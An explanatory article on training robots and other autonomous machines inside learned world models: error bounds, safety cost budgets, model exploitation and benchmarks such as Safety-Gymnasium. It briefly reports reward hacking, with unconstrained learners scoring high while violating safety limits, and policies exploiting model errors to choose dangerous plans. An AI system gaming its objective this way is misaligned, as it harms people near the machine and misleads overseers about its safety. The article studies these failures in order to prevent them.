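# Does training autonomous systems inside learned world models reduce real-world harm?

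## What a learned world model is and how it could prevent harm

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next if a machine takes a given action. It can take a robot's camera image and a command to turn left, and generate the image the camera should show a fraction of a second later. It can then use that image and another command to generate the next one, and so on. A robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant controller can practise on these predictions without injuring anyone in a collision, much as a pilot practises in a flight simulator.

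That much is true by construction. Evidence is still needed on whether the practice reduces real-world injury and damage, both during learning and after release. The model can be wrong, and a machine that learned from wrong predictions keeps those errors when it is deployed among people.

The idea is decades old. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a program that alternated real steps through a small maze with hypothetical steps in a model it learned along the way. With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, it generally found the best path by its fourth trip. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) took a similar approach with neural networks and images. They trained a player for a shooting game entirely inside a learned model of the game, then moved it to the game itself.

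### Recordings or equations

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define a world model by its use in deciding what to do. A network that generates a believable video of a warehouse does not qualify on that ground alone, because its predictions also have to change in the right way when the action changes. They write this as a probability,

p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊H | xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁),

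where xₜ is the state now, the a's are the next H actions and the x's on the left are the states that follow. (Their full version adds a written instruction.) The state may be a camera image, a compressed numerical summary of one, or a list of objects and their positions.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's actions from what it observes. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A world model predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action in a given situation. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions, produced either by alternating between the policy and the world model or by running the policy on a real machine.

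The older way to get practice without risk is a hand-built simulator, which engineers program from physical equations and rules, so they can inspect its assumptions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid, simplify contact and friction to save computing time, and rarely model the battery. People usually appear as simplified agents with preset movements and a few basic reactions. An engineer who knows these limits knows not to rely on the simulator to predict how soft packaging will behave or when a tired worker will step backwards.

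A learned model depends on its recordings covering the situations that matter and on its network generalising sensibly between them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these assumptions about data and generalisation with the explicit validity assumptions of physics-based models. For example, in *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), a study of industrial mobile robots, the team used a navigation world model released by NVIDIA in a research and development centre full of dollies and iw.hub transport robots. The released model had no category for either, so the team reassigned the fence and cone categories to them during further training.

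Recordings have the advantage of capturing how real pedestrians behave, so programmers don't have to script that behavior. But they show how people behaved around the machine as it drove at the time, and people may behave differently around one that drives faster or more assertively.

### The training loop

Take a warehouse robot that carries goods between racks and has to learn to keep clear of people.

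Training starts with recorded experience. The robot drives under the control of a person or a cautious existing program, and logs its camera images, its commands and what happened next. In the intralogistics study, the robot instead explored at random in a digital twin, a simulated copy of one site, so nobody had to be near a real machine moving at random.

An optimiser then adjusts the network until its predicted next observation matches the recorded one. Small errors build up once the network runs on its own output, so a good one-step prediction is not enough. The intralogistics team therefore gave the model five real frames, had it predict the following frames from the recorded commands alone, and compared its predictions with the true scene at increasingly long horizons.

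The policy can now practise inside the model, starting from a recorded scene such as a worker stepping out from between two racks. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and these two steps repeat for several seconds of simulated time, producing one rollout. Because the policy picks its actions with some randomness, the same scene yields many different rollouts. The robot might brake early in one and clip the worker's heel in another.

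Each rollout then gets two scores. The reward measures progress on the task, here the delivery. The safety cost, which is kept separate from the reward, increases with each unsafe event, such as a collision. The designer decides what counts as unsafe, and this can include more than contact. *NavThinker* (2026), a system for robots that move among people, uses its world model to forecast where people will walk for each action the robot might take. It penalises the policy for coming too close to those predicted positions, though it includes the penalty in the reward.

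The update makes actions from better rollouts more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. In this process, called training in imagination, the policy learns from generated rollouts, and no real machine moves during the update.

Finally, the robot returns to the warehouse floor with its new policy, and recording resumes. This second round is needed because a changed policy gets into situations that the first round did not contain. A robot that has learned to take corners tightly will meet people at distances the old policy never produced, where the model's predictions were extrapolations. Offline training omits the second round and uses only a fixed set of recordings.

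### A budget for harm

If a designer subtracts the safety cost from the reward and maximises the difference, the outcome depends on how heavily the cost is weighted. With too small a weight, a fast robot that sometimes hits people outscores a slow one that never does. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues for keeping cost separate from reward for this reason, to guard against reward hacking, where a learner earns a high score by harmful means. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Physical AI* (2026) recounts that in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, learners without a constraint earned high rewards while violating the safety limits.

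The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. Among all policies π, the learner looks for the one that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward and cₜ the safety cost at step t, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. E is the average over rollouts, and the budget d is the largest average cost the designer will accept.

*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms in a video world model, shows how a computer enforces such a limit. For each starting scene it generates 16 imagined rollouts. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the mean of its 16 riskiest steps, a stand-in for the sum in the formula, and the budget is 0.2. The learner then ranks each rollout within its group, once on reward and once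 on cost, and subtracts the second from the first after multiplying it by a weight η. The weight moves by itself:

η ← max(0, η + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2)).

If the 16 rollouts have an average cost of 0.6, η rises by 0.02 and the next update penalizes contact slightly more. Once the average drops below 0.2, η falls and the policy can go back to improving at the task.

The constraint limits only average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause serious injuries. Suppose brushing against a worker has a cost of 1 and seriously injuring one has a cost of 100. A policy that brushes against someone once in 100 trips and a policy that seriously injures someone once in 10,000 trips both have an average cost of 0.01 per trip, so both meet the same budget. *Physical AI* notes that a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about any individual run. To address this weakness, *From Cumulative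 Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on each action, which is recalculated during operation from the remaining budget and time.

When a policy trains inside a learned world model, the costs summed against its budget are the model's predictions, so the policy can stay within budget in the model and exceed it in the real world.

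### Training, planning and evaluation

The loop above uses the model to train a policy. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from two other uses, and the same model error causes different problems in each of the three.

A policy trained inside a learned world model may not use that model after deployment. It keeps what it learned, including any errors, and correcting the model later does not change the policy unless it is retrained.

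In planning, the machine keeps using the model during operation. The warehouse robot tries several sequences of movements in the model before it moves, executes the most promising one, takes a new camera image and repeats the process. A bad prediction can directly cause a bad movement, though the planner starts afresh from each new image.

To evaluate a finished policy, engineers run it inside a world model and measure how often it fails. *Physical Canvas* (2026), a world model that predicts touch as well as vision, is used for both evaluation and training. In evaluation, each policy starts from a real observation and then acts on generated ones, and the team compares its success rate in the model with its success rate on the real robot under the same criteria. Wang and colleagues caution that the value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test. If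 engineers train and evaluate a policy in the same model, an error that misled the policy in training will also inflate its success rate in evaluation.

### The sim-to-real gap

All three uses depend on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and write it as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

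where J is the average total reward that policy π earns in each setting. They keep it apart from the "reality gap", the difference between the two environments themselves. Usage varies: *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies one umbrella term to every discrepancy between a simulated thing and its real counterpart.

A policy can transfer well from a crude simulator if the simulator's faults happen not to affect it, and badly from a good one if training has led it to the few places where the simulator is wrong. Researchers call the second case model exploitation, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) names it as the central risk of learned environments. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a failed transfer can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

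To measure harm, the formula should compare safety costs as well as rewards, and it should keep the sign of the difference. If a policy collides once in 100 imagined trips and once in 1,000 real ones, the gap is harmless because the simulation overstates the danger. If the two rates were reversed, the gap would be the same size, but the simulation would understate the danger tenfold.

### Three ways harm could fall

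The most direct way a world model could prevent harm is by reducing the number of dangerous trials during learning. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors, and training inside a world model moves them from the real world to a computer. A test of this benefit would count real unsafe events throughout learning, including while the first recordings are collected, and compare machines trained with a world model to machines that reached the same skill without one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* sets the standard for such a count, tolerating poor performance during learning but requiring safety in every episode. The result depends heavily on how the other machines are trained. Few warehouses would let an untrained robot learn around staff, so the realistic alternative is often a hand-built simulator, where collisions also injure nobody. The benefit of a learned model is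 therefore only the real trials it removes beyond those the simulator would remove.

A learned world model lets a policy practice for dangerous events that can't be staged repeatedly in reality, such as a worker falling in front of a loaded truck. The policy can rehearse the fall as often as computing resources allow. To test whether this helps, researchers would need to compare the policy's behavior with and without the rehearsal when the hazard, or a physical stand-in such as a dummy, appears in reality. A high score on the imagined fall would be weak evidence, because the model may have learned about a rare event from very few recordings. *SafeDojo* used 1,500 recorded attempts for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, and every collision came from a hand-built simulator. For the real robot arm, it added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones. Its imagined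 collisions therefore reflect the hand-built simulator's assumptions about contact.

Engineers could also reduce harm by using the world model to find faults in a system before release, provided they repair them. To show that this works, they would record the failures the model predicts, then run real tests to see which occur. Agreement between average success rates in the model and in real tests is useful but not sufficient. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* also calls for the model to rank policies in the same order as real tests do. For safety, the key measure is the number of real failures the model missed, because their causes would remain in the released product.

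Wang and colleagues sort all these kinds of evidence into four levels: how accurate the predictions are, what a planner or learner chooses using them, what the machine does when it carries out those choices, and how it performs over sustained deployment. Success at one level does not establish success at the next. A claim that real harm fell requires evidence from at least the third level, and a claim about the years after release requires evidence from the fourth.

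### Dreamer 4: learning without touching the world

The fullest demonstration of offline training so far was in a video game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4 at Google DeepMind and tasked it with getting a diamond in Minecraft, where players dig for materials and craft tools from them. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

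Dreamer 4 trained only on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, with video, key presses, mouse movements and a log of game events, and did not act in the game itself until the test. A network first learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to imitate the contractors on 20 tasks, such as mining a particular material, and to predict whether a task had succeeded. Finally, the policy practised on imagined rollouts that began from recorded moments, with a penalty for straying far from its imitation of the players.

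The test ran for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each, in randomly generated worlds. Dreamer 4 reached each milestone up to the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A large pretrained vision-language model, further trained to imitate the same recordings, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after training inside its world model than after its imitation phase alone, with larger gains on harder milestones.

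Hafner and colleagues chose the offline setting with robots in mind. They argue that running a partly trained policy on a physical robot is often unsafe, and that it is hard to reset the scene after each attempt and provide rewards in real time. Their policy performed well beyond imitation without a single live attempt, which makes it technically credible that world models could reduce the number of dangerous trials. However, the result does not measure harm. The scores count items, the training included no penalty for unsafe behavior, and the 71% failure rate on the iron pickaxe would be alarming in a machine working near people. The team also trained the world model on robot video, and people could steer a simulated arm to lift objects or flip a bowl, but no policy from that model was used to control a real arm.

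A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. But its memory reached back only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed without cause. Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game". In a warehouse model with the same memory limit, a worker who walked behind a rack could disappear from the simulation ten seconds later.

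One of their side experiments is relevant to rehearsing rare hazards. The team trained the model on video of the whole game but gave it the matching key presses only for ordinary landscapes. They then tested it in two regions that look entirely different, one of them an underworld of lava. On two measures of image accuracy, it reached 76% and 80% of the scores of a model given all the key presses. When the team left out the underworld footage altogether, the model predicted that region poorly. If the same holds for physical machines, footage of accidents could be useful for training even where nobody logged the machine's commands, but predictions about hazards that no camera has recorded would still be unreliable.

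## How errors in the model become errors about danger

Small errors build up over a rollout, so a world model that is almost right at every step can still be badly wrong about how dangerous a policy is. Training makes this worse because it selects actions that score well, and some score well only because the model mispredicts their effects.

### How small errors add up

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in reality, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards. Their Lemma 1 is

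|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

Here M is the real environment, M̂ is the learned model, J is the return of policy π in each, and γ is the discount factor. The dynamics error ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and real next states, and the reward error ε_rew is the largest difference between the predicted and real rewards, both taken over all states and actions.

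The three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. L_f is the constant for the real dynamics, L_r for the real reward and L_π for the policy. If L_π is 0.25, moving a person one metre closer to the robot changes the robot's action by at most 0.25 units.

The proof follows a real robot and an imagined one from the same starting point. After one step they are at most ε_dyn apart. The policy then receives slightly different states and outputs slightly different actions. As a result, the next step multiplies the distance between the robots by up to L_f(1 + L_π), and the model adds a new error of up to ε_dyn. At every step, the robots' rewards differ by at most L_r(1 + L_π) times the distance between them, plus the reward model's error. Discounting and summing these differences gives the formula.

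In one example, the discount is 0.9, the Lipschitz constants are 0.8 for the dynamics, 0.25 for the policy and 1 for the reward, and the reward and dynamics errors are both 0.01. Then L_f(1 + L_π) is exactly 1, so old errors neither grow nor shrink, and the two robots drift apart by up to 0.01 per step. The reward error contributes 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 and the dynamics error contributes 112.5 × 0.01 = 1.125, so the gap can reach 1.225. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, and the gap is about 12% of the full range.

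The lemma holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, and in the example it is 0.9. This limit is tight for a machine that works near people, because emergency braking requires a policy whose action changes sharply when the scene changes a little. If L_π rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the product becomes 1.08 and the lemma gives no bound. Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

### The same formula for safety cost

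Nothing in the proof depends on the reward being desirable. Replace the reward at each step with the safety cost, and the same steps bound the difference between imagined and real discounted cost:

|C(π, M) − C(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_cost / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_c(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))],

where ε_cost is the largest mistake in the predicted cost and L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the true cost. With the numbers above, a policy that has an imagined cost of 0.3 could have a real cost of 1.525. If the safety budget is 0.5, the policy passes comfortably in the model and may exceed the budget threefold in reality.

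The substitution works only if the cost is graded, for example if it rises steadily as the robot comes within a metre of a person. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small movement can change it by 1. Contact also makes the dynamics abrupt, which raises L_f, because a cart that just clips the corner of a rack can end up far from one that just misses it.

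### How tight the bound is

Timor and colleagues checked the lemma on 525 small test problems in which they could calculate every quantity. In 150 of them, the dynamics and rewards were synthetic and designed to meet the lemma's assumptions. The other 375 came from a standard control problem with a quadratic reward, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition only within a limited region. The bound held in all 525. At the median, it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. But in the worst cases the gap reached 99.9% of the bound, so an engineer can't safely divide the bound by 65.

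All 525 problems had deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. People who share a warehouse with a robot don't behave that predictably. Extending the check to random outcomes would require revisiting the lemma's assumptions.

In the worked example, most of the gap came from the dynamics error. Another of the team's experiments suggests that this error can also be harder to reduce than the reward error. The team trained separate networks to predict the next state and the reward in a synthetic control task. The dynamics error fell in proportion to N^−0.11, where N is the number of samples, and the reward error in proportion to N^−0.96. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes about 545 times as much. The rates depend on the task, though, and in the team's simpler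 control problems both errors fell at about the same speed.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

So far the policy has been fixed. Training changes it, and always towards whatever the model scores well.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true 5% risk of a collision. The model's risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the plan that looks safest has an estimated risk of about 5 − 2.5 × 2 = 0%, although its true risk is 5%. With only 10 plans, the lowest estimate would be about 1.9%. The more plans the planner compares, the more it underestimates the risk of the one that looks safest.

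The effect is stronger when the model knows some plans better than others. Suppose that 50 of the plans are familiar, with a true risk of 5% and an error of 0.5 points, and the other 50 are unfamiliar, with a true risk of 7% and an error of 2 points. The safest-looking familiar plan appears to have a risk of about 3.9%, and the safest-looking unfamiliar plan about 2.5%, so the planner will usually choose the unfamiliar plan, although it is more dangerous. Model exploitation arises in this way because the planner cannot distinguish a plan whose risk the model greatly underestimates from one that is actually safe.

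Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the model's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path. The planner then selects that path, and a delay in carrying out the command may leave too little time to stop.

Generating more rollouts doesn't solve the problem. Timor and colleagues prove that random noise in the reward, if it averages to zero, leaves one common type of policy update correct on average, and that the noise has less effect as the number of rollouts grows. But a systematic bias can cause an error in the update that remains however many rollouts are used. By the same reasoning, if a cost network always fails to detect thin cables, more rollouts won't correct the error.

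### Average error and the error that matters

Engineers usually test a world model on recordings held back from training and report its average error. That average describes the places the recorded policy went. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand took place near a loading dock, where the model's error is 1, and the error everywhere else is 0.001. The average error is about 0.002. If a new policy trained in the model learns a shortcut and spends half its time near the dock, the same model's average error along the new path is about 0.5, 250 times higher.

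*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) constructs an example in which a model error ruins a policy. One action leads to a region where every further action has a negative reward, and the policy that produced the recordings almost never takes it. Because the recordings barely cover that region, errors there have almost no effect on the model's training loss, and the model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state in it. The best reward actually available elsewhere is 1 per step, so the best policy according to the model takes the bad action every time.

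Lemma 1 avoids this problem by using the worst error over all states and actions, but nobody can measure that for a real machine. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start from the average error under the data-collecting policy, which engineers can estimate, and add a charge for how far the new policy has moved:

real return ≥ model return − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)].

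The largest reward per step is r_max. The model error ε_m is the average difference between predicted and real outcome probabilities, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest difference between the action probabilities of the old and new policies. Both ε_m and ε_π lie between 0 and 1. If the discount is 0.9, r_max is 1, and ε_m and ε_π are both 0.01, the real return could be up to 5.8 lower than the model's, where the highest possible return is 10. The policy shift accounts for 4.0 of that difference and the model error for 1.8.

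This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the model generalises as badly as possible. Janner and colleagues also measured the error in practice by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later versions of that policy. The error grew as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

### Short rollouts

Keeping rollouts short can limit how much error builds up. Janner and colleagues do this in model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each imagined rollout from a real recorded state, runs the current policy in the model for k steps, and stops. Even if a task lasts 1,000 steps, the model never has to predict more than k in a row.

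They then ask how long k should be. With ε_m′ as the model's error under the new policy, the real return is at least the return under this scheme minus

2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m′ / (1 − γ)].

The terms with ε_π shrink as the rollout length k grows, because a longer rollout includes more of the new policy's behaviour. The term with ε_m′ grows with k, because model errors accumulate. With a discount of 0.9 and a policy shift ε_π of 0.01, the best length is 22 steps if ε_m′ is 0.001 and 7 steps if it is 0.005. If ε_m′ reaches 0.01, the model no longer helps. In the version of the bound that uses only the error on old data, the best length is always zero, so the argument for using the model depends on how well it generalises to the new policy.

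The experiments broadly support this. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the test environment, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the return, which is safer than overestimating it. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the test environment to match a leading method without a model at 3 million. A tenfold cut in real steps would matter for safety if those steps were dangerous, but these experiments all ran in hand-built simulators and did not count unsafe events.

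Short rollouts can end before a hazard causes harm. At ten decisions per second, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds. If a loaded truck takes three seconds to stop, the collision caused by a late decision happens after the rollout ends. A separate network then has to estimate what happens afterwards, and it can be wrong too.

A fixed rollout length also applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar places. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead stops each rollout based on the model's uncertainty, to keep it within a region where the model is reliable, and proves an improvement bound for that region. The result depends on how good the uncertainty estimate is.

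### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Offline training can't correct a wrong model with new data, so it needs stronger protection. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error when the machine takes action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of a state is the return the policy can expect from there. If the model predicts the wrong next state at one step, the estimated return is off by the difference in true value between the predicted state and the real one. That difference is at most a constant c times the model's error. Setting λ = γc and subtracting λu at every step therefore removes at least as much as the model's errors could have added to the estimated return, so the real return is never lower than the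 penalised return in the model.

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, c is 10 and λ is 9. A step with an estimated error of 0.1 loses 0.9, nearly everything it could earn. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − 2λε_u(π)],

where J is the real return and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path of policy π in the model. The policy that made the recordings should have a small ε_u, since the model learned from its data, so the new policy should do about as well or better.

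In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a hard boundary instead. They call a state and action "known" if they can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. Any other state and action sends the simulated machine to a halt state, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If the model also has the right starting states, a policy's real return is at least its return in this pessimistic model minus 2γR_max α / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount and R_max is the largest reward. With a discount of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and α at 0.01, that margin is 1.8. The learner gives up good policies that pass through unknown states and actions, and it loses more the earlier they do so.

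Both guarantees depend on the error estimate. In MOPO, u must be at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action. In MOReL, every state labelled "known" must have a true error below α. If u is too small in even one region, training may lead the policy there, for the same reason that the planner chose the unfamiliar plans.

In practice, MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts the spread of its own output, and uses the largest spread to estimate the model's error. Yu and colleagues admit that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they choose λ by hand. If the networks are confidently wrong, they predict small spreads, so the penalty is small where it should be large. How often this happens has to be measured.

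Even without the guarantee, the penalty usually helped. MOPO scored higher than the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 simulated walking and running datasets. The exception was a dataset for the one-legged Hopper that contained many expert runs. MOPO scored 24 on it, the version without a penalty scored 56, and plain imitation of the recordings scored 112. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle, although its recordings only showed it running straight ahead. The robot scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, while the best recorded attempt scored 2,312. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train policies for real robots, and engineers again choose its strength.

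### Extending the theory to safety limits

A penalty on reward doesn't enforce a safety budget. The learner can accept it whenever the task pays enough, and the predicted safety cost stays as it was. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add the penalty to the cost instead, so that uncertainty uses up the budget. They start from a one-sided relative of the bound above:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γL_C / (1 − γ) × D_W].

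D_W measures the distance between simulated and real outcomes at each step, and L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost. If the penalty is at least as large as the bracketed term everywhere, a policy that stays within the budget with the penalty included also stays within it in reality.

SPiDR estimates the penalty by running the same action in several versions of a hand-built simulator, each with different physical parameters, and measuring how much the results vary. The team trained policies for a small race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. On the real machines, SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety budget, while policies from ordinary training on varied simulators went well over it, although they had met it in simulation. This is encouraging, but the team ran only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the legged robot.

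SPiDR can fail if every version of the simulator leaves out the same effect, because the versions will then agree. In one test, though, it was the only method that met the budget even though the training simulator lacked some of the physics in the test simulator. Its penalty can also rule out behavior that is safe in reality.

Delgrange and colleagues limit the policy rather than the score. In their theory of safe policy improvement, each update may change the probability of any action only by a small factor, which must stay below 1/γ. With a discount of 0.9, no action may become more than about 11% more likely in one update. The new policy then visits much the same states as the old one, so the average error on the old policy's data is enough, and nobody needs to know the worst error everywhere. They prove that

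real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ.

The margin ζ grows with the model's average errors and the length of an episode. It also includes the factor 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ), where D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. When the discount γ is 0.9, this factor is about 29 for a 5% increase and 120 for a 10% increase, so smaller updates allow much stronger guarantees. Dreamer 4 similarly penalizes departures from its imitation of human players, but without the proof.

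"Safe" here means only that the new policy's return isn't much worse than the old one's. A robot can satisfy the theorem while bumping into people as often as before, unless the reward counts the bumps. In tests on 57 Atari games, the team's main algorithm outperformed the standard methods in the comparison, but it learned from real game steps. A variant that trained the policy on imagined rollouts made progress in several games but had a lower median score than the standard methods.

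Other theoretical work handles safety costs more directly but makes its own assumptions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* keeps a set of all models plausible given the data so far, but it assumes that the engineer knows the Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics, reward and cost. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on test data to set a margin that should contain a chosen share of future errors. Standard conformal prediction assumes that future situations resemble the test data. A changing policy can violate that assumption, so the paper's method collects new data with the latest policy in each round of training.

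According to *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), guarantees for learners that combine a model with a cost budget often cover only simplified problems, such as those with a finite number of states. Most such budgets limit average cost, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes guarantees of this kind as too weak for highly safety-critical uses.

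### The size of the error

These results all require the model's error as an input but don't provide a way to find it. As and colleagues note that the distance between simulation and reality and the constant L_C are both unknown in advance, and that estimating them requires data from the real system. That data has to come from the places where the trained policy will go. Measuring the error near a hazard can therefore mean driving a real machine close to it, which training in a model was supposed to avoid.

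Without a measurement, the formulas leave a wide range for the acceptable dynamics error. In the worked example, keeping the dynamics term below 0.1 requires a dynamics error below 0.0009. If the bound is 65 times too loose, as it was at the median of the 525 test problems, an error of 0.058 would be small enough. An engineer can't determine from theory which figure applies to a particular warehouse robot. Testing the model on held-out recordings doesn't settle it either, because this gives an average error over familiar situations, and the recordings may contain very few dangerous ones.

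A machine can also estimate its model's error while it operates by comparing each prediction with what then happens. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses these estimates to adjust a safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous actions, and reports better safety than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. The filter can respond to an error only after the model has made it, so the method has no formal safety guarantee.

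## Benchmark tests of safety violations during and after training

Researchers can count unsafe events during or after training, and a method can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, if a robot clips racks 5,000 times in training and then never again, a results table for the finished policy would show no collisions.

Violations after training matter more when many machines will use the policy, because training happens once but every copy of the policy repeats its flaws. A company with 10,000 robots on the road should therefore worry mainly about the finished policy. For a laboratory with one expensive arm, or a plant controller that has to learn on live equipment, violations during training may rule a method out.

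### The Lagrangian method

Most of the methods tested on these benchmarks enforce the safety budget with the Lagrangian method, which charges the policy for every unit of cost over budget and adjusts the price during training. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, write the problem for a single budget as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)].

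Here J(π) is the policy's expected reward, C(π) its expected safety cost, d the budget and λ the penalty weight, called the Lagrange multiplier. If the policy is over budget, λ can grow without limit and drive the expression to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is at λ = 0, where the expression equals the expected reward. The best policy under this formula is therefore the one with the highest expected reward among those within budget.

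An algorithm can't apply an infinite penalty, so it raises the penalty weight λ in steps while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it once the cost falls below the budget. Each step is the cost minus the budget, multiplied by a small number μ. *SafeDojo* updates its weight η by the same rule.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the learner can choose between a fast policy, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 60, and a careful one, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. With λ at 0, the fast policy wins. If μ is 0.001, each update under the fast policy adds 0.035 to λ. After eight updates λ is 0.28, the fast policy scores 20.2 and the careful one 21.4, so the learner switches. The careful policy is under budget, so λ now falls by 0.005 per update, and seven updates later the fast policy scores higher again. Real policies change more gradually, but their cost can swing around the budget in the same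 way. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) credit PID Lagrangian, a variant that also takes into account how fast the cost is rising, with solving this problem.

In the example, the penalty for collisions rose only because the policy had already exceeded its collision limit for eight rounds. Without a world model, a learner exceeds the limit through real collisions. Training inside a world model can make those excess collisions simulated instead, provided that the model predicts them.

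Yarden As and colleagues applied the method inside a world model in LAMBDA. It draws several plausible versions of the model, runs the policy in each, and uses the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost. The high reward estimate encourages exploration, except where the model might be wrong about danger, which the high cost estimate discourages exploring. LAMBDA stayed within its cost budget on all six tasks of a Safety Gym test suite, using only small camera images as input.

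### SafeDreamer and a budget near zero

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is now the usual benchmark for this work. Simple robots drive to a goal, push a box or press buttons among obstacles. The benchmark records a safety violation when a robot enters a marked danger zone, touches a pillar or a fragile vase, or hits one of the moving objects called gremlins. The robots and their surroundings are simulated in MuJoCo, a hand-built physics simulator, so the "real" steps in these experiments are simulator steps, and the world model is a learned imitation of the simulator.

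*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) aimed to bring the cost close to zero. It adapted DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, so that its world model predicts a safety cost alongside the reward. In the version that trains in imagination, the policy acts for 15 imagined steps from a recorded situation. Separate networks estimate the reward and cost still to come after those steps, and a Lagrange multiplier sets their relative weight. Other versions plan before every action. They generate hundreds of candidate action sequences in the model and drop those whose predicted cost is over the limit. If too few survive, the planner minimizes predicted cost and ignores the reward.

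After 2 million steps on five image-based tasks, the version of SafeDreamer trained in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% fewer safety violations. Huang and colleagues gave LAMBDA the same limit as SafeDreamer, 2 violations per episode, instead of its usual 25. In most tests they kept SafeDreamer's limit above zero because it predicts slightly more than zero violations even in a completely safe place, so a planner with a zero limit would reject every option.

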